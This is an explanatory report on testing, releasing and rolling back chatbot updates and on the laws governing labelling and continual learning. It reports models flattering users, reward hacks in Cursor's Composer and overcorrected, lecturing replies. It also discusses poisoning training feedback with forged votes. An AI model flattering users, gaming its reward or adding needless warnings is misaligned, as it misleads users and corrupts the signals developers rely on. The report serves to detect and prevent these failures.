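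A vague objection should be investigated before the developer decides whether to approve the update. If a tester says that a model feels off, the developer can show reviewers 200 pairs of answers, one from each version in random order, and ask which is more flattering. If reviewers pick the new version in 120 pairs, a count that high or higher would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The test takes a day or two and gives the developer evidence to consider alongside A/B test results.

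### How many people a small release needs

If nobody blocks the update, the developer releases it to a small random group of users and keeps a comparison group on the old model over the same period. Comparing this week's users with last week's would mix the effect of the update with the effects of exams, holidays and the news.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the update changes how often users leave a heart. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the rate it wants to be able to detect, then

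messages per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 0.10% to 0.11%, the formula gives the earlier figure of about 1.6 million messages per group.

The calculation assumes that messages are independent, which is false because some people leave hearts often and others never do. If each user sends m messages and the correlation between reactions from the same user is r, the developer has to multiply the result by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95.

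| Relative change from a rate of 0.1% | Messages per group if independent | With 20 correlated messages per user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 million | 12.5 million |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 20% | 430,000 | 840,000 |
| 100% | 24,000 | 46,000 |

The requirement grows further if a few people send most of the messages. The developer should assign each user, rather than each message, to one version, because one flattering answer can affect how the same person reacts to the next.

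Serious harm can be just as hard to detect. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. An update that raised this share by a tenth would affect another 56,000. Detecting such a rise takes about 2.35 million users per group, which is 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time but more than most services have in total. Smaller developers therefore have to rely more on targeted tests and reading conversations. If reviewers find no serious failure in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

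Keeping the comparison group on the original version remains useful after everyone else gets the update. If two successive updates each make a model 10% more flattering, comparing the second with the first shows only the latest 10% increase, while comparing it with the original shows the full 21%. This matters in a case like GPT-4o's, where the previous version was already too sycophantic. The group should still get urgent safety fixes, so the comparison can't perfectly isolate the updates' effects.

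### Why higher approval doesn't prove that an update is better

With enough users, a developer can be almost certain that approval has risen without knowing why. Suppose people share their own work in 10% of conversations, and the old model gets a thumbs-up on 2% of answers of every kind. The new model praises all work, so its approval rate in those conversations rises to 5%. Its other answers are slightly worse, so their approval rate falls to 1.9%. Overall approval rises by about 10%, from 2% to 2.21% (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1.9%), even though the answers have become worse in both kinds of conversation.

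The problem is worse when the developer has trained the model on the same votes. A rise in thumbs-up then shows that the training worked, but not that users are better off. OpenAI's post says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

Users also approve of answers before they have reason to regret relying on them. For example, someone may discover an error in their business plan months after the model praised it. The developer can't wait for all such problems to surface, but it can have people check a sample of the newly popular answers for accuracy and unjustified praise. If approval rises but those checks find no improvement, the developer should hold the update until it can explain the discrepancy.

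### Stop conditions and rollback

The developer should write down which results will stop the release before the test starts, because people who want to launch can easily explain away a bad number later. The thresholds below are invented, and a developer should base its own on the normal variation between two groups that use the same model.

| Measure | Example of a stop condition |
|---|---|
| Unjustified praise | Reviewers find it more often in the new version's answers in over 55% of blind comparisons |
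| Lecturing and needless warnings | The same threshold |
| Factual errors in popular answers | A rise of more than 5% |
| Serious harm | Any confirmed case pauses the rollout until a named reviewer has examined it |
| Approval | A rise much larger than earlier tests predicted pauses the rollout |

The second row guards against overcorrection. By March 2026, ChatGPT users were complaining that conversations felt like therapy sessions, The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality*. OpenAI then reduced phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." in GPT-5.3 Instant and said the update directly reflected user feedback. A test for flattery alone would have missed this complaint.

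Frequent checks need stricter thresholds. If a developer checks one measure five times during a test and stops the update whenever the result is significant at the 5% level, it will stop a harmless update about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten checks. The betting method for votes described earlier avoids this problem.

A stop condition is useful only if the developer can act on it quickly. OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours of concluding that the model was misbehaving, but such changes have a more limited effect than further training, according to its GPT-5 system card. The full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

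Before each release, the developer should rehearse a rollback on a small share of traffic and time it. The rehearsal has to restore everything that changed with the model, including the system prompt, the memory settings and any router (a component that decides which model answers a request). OpenAI continuously trained GPT-5's router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred, so restoring the language model alone could leave some learned behaviour in place.

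The developer also has to choose which version to restore. The previous version is the easiest choice, but GG shows that it may share the fault. A safer choice is the most recent version that passes the current tests, including any the developer wrote in response to the failure.

### Removing bad feedback after training

Rolling back an update protects users but leaves the bad feedback in the dataset, so the next training run will use it again. Deleting the feedback does not change models that have already learned from it.

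Suppose a developer is on checkpoint 20 when it discovers that batch 12 contained hundreds of dishonest votes for a false claim about water filters. Checkpoint 12 was trained on those votes, and each later checkpoint started from the one before. The developer should restore checkpoint 11, remove the votes and train again from there. If a reward model was also trained on batch 12, the developer has to retrain that model too, or the model will keep rewarding the false claim.

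Batches 13 to 20 are harder to deal with because, even if the votes in them are honest, people were judging answers from models that the dishonest votes had already changed. Those answers also differ from what the restored model would write. Jackson and colleagues say that training on another model's answers makes learning harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. It is therefore better to collect new feedback on the restored model's answers where possible, and to use the old batches only after checking them.

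The same applies to votes that users cast while a sycophantic version was live. OpenAI didn't say in its account what it did with the votes from late April 2025. A developer that trained on such votes would be learning from reactions to a version it had withdrawn.

Finally, the developer should ask the new checkpoint open-ended questions about water filters and compare its answers with those of checkpoint 11. If the new checkpoint still makes the false claim, either the developer missed some votes or the claim came from somewhere else.

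### When updates come every few hours

Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer leaves time for automated tests but not for most of these steps. A live test of each version is often impossible at this pace. A service with 10 million messages a day handles about 2.1 million in five hours. Even with half of its users on the new version, each group would send just over a million messages, too few to detect a 10% change in a reaction given to 0.1% of them. Changes in signals that appear on a fifth of messages would show up in time, but harm to a small group of users would not.

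Small losses can also accumulate. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 versions a week. If the checks allow each version to be up to 1% worse than the last, the model could pass them all and still end the week 29% worse (0.99³⁴ = 0.71). The developer should therefore compare each version with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed version from at least a week earlier.

A workable arrangement is to let automated tests approve ordinary updates, have people read a sample of answers every day, and require full approval once a week before a new version becomes the fixed baseline. Any change to the reward, the signals or the filters should get full approval first, because it can alter what all later updates learn.

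Short update cycles keep the training data current and let a developer repair faults within hours. But some faults spread before the developer notices them. OpenAI needed two days after the full rollout to conclude that HH was not behaving as intended. A five-hour cycle would have produced nine more updates in that time, each trained partly on votes from people who liked the flattery.

A developer can let an automatic alarm or a single engineer restore an approved version immediately, while new versions wait for their checks. Update cycles may also lengthen without any change in policy. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect coding models to work on longer tasks and receive user feedback only every few hours or less often.

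### What developers publish

OpenAI has published the most about this process, including an account of a failure, test results for new models and an evaluation of its own forecasts. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card was the first in which it tried the replay method, and it included similar estimates in the GPT-5.5 card.

Meta's researchers have published results for eight releases of their chatbot characters, including the one that failed, and the limit on predicted preference that they adopted afterwards. Cursor describes its update cycle and two reward hacks, but doesn't say what results would stop a release.

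Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of real conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Outsiders can use such published figures to judge a model, but the figures don't show how a developer decides whether to release the next one.

None of these accounts includes a full set of stop conditions, the size of a long-term comparison group, or a procedure for removing bad feedback from a trained model, though the companies may have all of these internally. Outsiders can run part of the check themselves by replaying public conversations. When OpenAI did this with conversations from the WildChat collection, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An auditor with access to the company should ask for the records of its last rollback rehearsal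 and its last blocked update.

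## What the law requires of labelling and of systems that keep learning

Outsiders can usually inspect a developer's labelling records only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. The most detailed law on the subject is the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, under Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the latest amendments to the Act.

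The Act's rules on labelling and on systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk AI. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring people's credit. AI can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. A chatbot that answers general questions usually falls outside both lists. But a company that repurposes the chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties below.

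Most of those duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, partly because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. Until the standards arrive, providers have only non-binding help, such as the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

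Article 43, on assessing a system before sale, and Article 72, on monitoring it afterwards, were not postponed and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They have had little effect so far because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national authorities also gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but a country must set up its authority before the authority can use them. No authority could have fined anyone for bad labelling under the Act yet.

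A system that reaches the market before its deadline is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. It is unclear how this applies to a system that keeps learning. Retraining on new votes arguably does not change the design, while adding a new reward signal could well count as a significant change. A provider that relies on this exemption should keep a record of the design as it stood at the deadline.

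### Labelling as part of data governance

The main rule on labelling is *Article 10* of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's website. It requires providers to have data governance practices that suit the system's purpose and cover "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, so the rule applies to preference labels and user votes.

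Providers also have to state what they assume the data measure. For example, a provider might assume that a heart reaction means the answer helped. Having to write that down would probably lead the provider to ask how often people leave a heart to say goodbye. Providers must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

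The data must also be representative enough for the purpose and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The requirement about errors suits factual labels better than preferences, because a minority's votes on a question of taste may contain no error, and deleting them could make the data less representative. A provider can defend keeping a divided vote if its records show that it first checked whether labellers had misunderstood the task or been careless.

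Article 10 sets no minimum level of labeller agreement, so a provider with a kappa of 0.4 may comply if it can explain the disagreement. A provider that reaches 0.9 by discarding every disputed item may still fail to comply.

### Feedback loops and data poisoning

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might rank men too high. If recruiters interview the people at the top of the list and the tool then trains on whom they hire, each round strengthens the original bias. The provider could weaken this loop by having recruiters also interview a random sample of lower-ranked applicants.

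Providers must also take suitable measures against data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. This wording is broad enough to cover forged votes and dishonest labellers, but Article 15 doesn't specify how many forged votes a system should be able to withstand. Finck (2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and in the equivalent rule for general-purpose models, and offers the analysis as a basis for standards and benchmarks.

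*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests keeping records of error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions. A provider could go further and test for feedback poisoning by attacking a private copy of its own pipeline. It would add increasing numbers of forged votes for a harmless false claim, retrain the model after each increase, and record how many votes it took before the model repeated the claim.

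### Approving changes in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show through an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which would be hard to manage for a system that updates every week.

Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider decided on it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this documentation to describe such changes in detail and explain how the provider will keep the system compliant. A statement that "the system improves with use" would not be specific enough. The documentation must also include labelling procedures, test results and the plan for monitoring after sale.

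The United States has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's non-binding guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The statute and the guidance concern medical devices, so they don't cover ordinary chatbots.

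A hypothetical bedside monitor warns nurses when a patient becomes unstable. It detects 92% of episodes and gives ten false alarms per patient per week. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on data from new hospitals if three intensive care doctors label every recording. The new version must detect at least 92% of episodes in a fixed test and give no more false alarms than before.

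The plan permits a retrained version that detects 93% of episodes and gives seven false alarms. The engineers then find that the monitor can predict instability 15 minutes before it starts. The manufacturer can't release this prediction feature under the plan, however well it works, because the plan covers only detecting episodes that have already begun. Replacing the three doctors with an AI labeller would also require a new application, even if the test results improved, because the plan specifies who labels the recordings.

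A chatbot developer could adopt the same arrangement voluntarily. Its plan might allow retraining on the kinds of votes it already uses, as long as sycophancy stays below a fixed limit. Adding thumbs-up votes as a new reward, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update, would then need full approval.

### Monitoring after sale

Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems have to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan. *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant chapter, includes an explanatory note from the Act describing such monitoring as key to managing the risks of systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, monitoring should also cover interactions with other AI systems, which could include an AI labeller whose verdicts are used in the next update.

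Without finished standards, it is partly a matter of judgement which records are enough. These would be useful evidence under each rule:

| Rule for high-risk systems | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Article 10: labelling and bias | Every version of the instructions, agreement before and after filtering, a log of discarded labels with reasons |
| Article 15: feedback loops and poisoning | Comparisons with a fixed older version, records of capped and quarantined votes, results of a test attack |
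| Article 43(4): changes decided in advance | A dated plan with numerical limits, and test results for every update |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | The monitoring plan, complaints and incidents, and what the provider changed in response |

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. The Office can demand access and explanations, and order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. For most breaches of the Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law. Fines for misleading an authority can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

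In the United States, the main general guidance on poisoning and monitoring is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends monitoring plans that collect input from users and cover incidents, recovery and changes to the system. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, includes attacks that change the labels of training data. A developer can use these documents as a checklist, and a customer can make them part of a contract, but NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring them.

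### What the EU asks about general-purpose models

Developers of the models behind chatbots have separate duties under the AI Act. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must document how they trained the model and how they obtained and selected the data. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary includes a question about whether the developer trained on users' interactions with the model, so readers should at least be able to learn whether the training data included conversations.

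The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. In its documentation form, developers describe the methods and resources used to annotate data, which would cover both paid and AI labellers. Developers give most of this information to authorities on request, so the public may never see it. For the most capable models, the code also lists user feedback as one possible source of information for monitoring after release.

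The code treats feedback mainly as something developers should document or use to monitor risks. It sets no minimum level of agreement between labellers, no entry test for them and no limit on training with thumbs-up votes. A developer could accurately describe a poor labelling process and meet this part of the code, but developers of the most capable models would still have to assess and reduce any systemic risks that resulted.

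### China's rules on labelling

China regulates labelling more directly. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, providers must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train and supervise labellers, assess the quality of labelling, and check a sample of labels for accuracy. These duties aren't limited to high-risk uses, so they cover ordinary chatbots that the EU's labelling rules don't. Regulators can require a provider to explain its labelling rules and the sources of its training data.

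A national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and adds detailed security requirements for labelling data for generative AI. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding by itself, but following it is one way for a provider to show that it is trying to comply with Article 8.

An earlier Chinese technical document, TC260-003 of February 2024, gives an example of numerical requirements for labelling. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, and nobody may both label and review within the same task. For other labels, people must check a sample from each batch and discard the whole batch if it contains illegal content. Providers are also supposed to allow enough time for each task, which many of the American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said they didn't get. A provider working today should take its figures from the newer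 standards.

TC260-003 also calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, of which 96% must pass. Reviewers check these items for illegal and harmful content, which does not measure agreement between labellers. A reviewer's approval of a label does not measure agreement either, because a reviewer who has seen the first label may simply accept it. A provider that follows such rules therefore still needs an overlap sample to measure agreement.

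The 2023 measures, the FDA's statute and NIST's framework set no minimum level of labeller agreement. A legal minimum would probably encourage providers to discard difficult items. It would be more useful to require developers to report the level of agreement measured before filtering and the number of labels they removed.

### Project Lily and the people reading conversations

Labels for training often come from people who read real conversations. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read and rate ChatGPT conversations. His evidence includes leaked internal documents and real prompts. Anthropic told him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

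According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor reads part of a conversation, summarises what the user wanted, and rates several possible answers from one to seven. One aim is to reduce sycophancy, so the project is also an example of having answers checked by people who weren't the ones being flattered. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes, and that one of them said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

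OpenAI hides usernames and runs conversations through a filter that removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. It admits the filter can miss identifying details that are unusual or have personal significance, especially in short conversations. Contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include a location. The summary may help them judge whether an answer suits the user, but it also makes the user easier to recognise. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret.

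Other companies let contractors see personal details too. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may access certain personal information.

The setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations is on by default for consumers and off for business and education customers. Switching it off doesn't remove earlier conversations. When Cox asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company didn't answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a web page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". A user who leaves the setting on may therefore have had access to this information without knowingly agreeing to anything.

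### Consent and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, and it covers chatbots whether or not they are high-risk under the AI Act. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent, and another is a legitimate interest, which doesn't require the user to agree but gives them the right to object. In either case, the company has to tell people what it does with their data. A default setting that users never changed is not valid consent, so a developer that trains on conversations by default needs another basis.

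Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* reports that on 3 July 2026 Italy's data protection authority penalised the company behind Character.AI, which has no office in the EU, partly over how it described training on users' conversations. The privacy notice said that user data "may be used to train and improve" its models, without separating the initial training from later training on conversations. Italian users could conclude that the company was already training on their chats, although it hadn't yet begun to use European users' data in this way. The notice was also available only in English for more than a year after the Italian version of the service launched, and it didn't properly explain the right to object. The decision suggests that a privacy notice worded broadly enough to cover any future use of data can break the law even before that use starts.

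Removing usernames doesn't necessarily take conversations outside the GDPR. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymous data. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, but a vendor that handles data on a company's instructions must treat it as personal if that company can still identify the people in it. Labelling vendors usually work on a developer's instructions. If the developer keeps the original accounts and could match them to the conversations, the vendor must treat the text as personal data, even if its labellers don't know who wrote it. The draft is open for comment until 30 October 2026, so this rule could still change.

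The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so privacy protection depends heavily on state law and on what a company promises. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as deception. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) directs Europeans to a separate version.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by putting one clear sentence next to the training setting, such as "People we hire may read your conversations to improve our models." The developer should also ask separately for permission to share what the chatbot remembers, and show labellers only the messages they need. People who refuse will be missing from the data, and they may be the ones who discuss the most sensitive subjects, so the developer should find another way to check how well the model handles such conversations, for example with volunteers.

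Pseudonyms let a developer trace dishonest votes, but they also keep conversations linked to a person, so the GDPR still applies to those conversations. The developer should store the key that connects pseudonyms to accounts separately and let very few people use it. The developer can also use the key to find the conversations of someone who asks for deletion and leave them out of the next training run.
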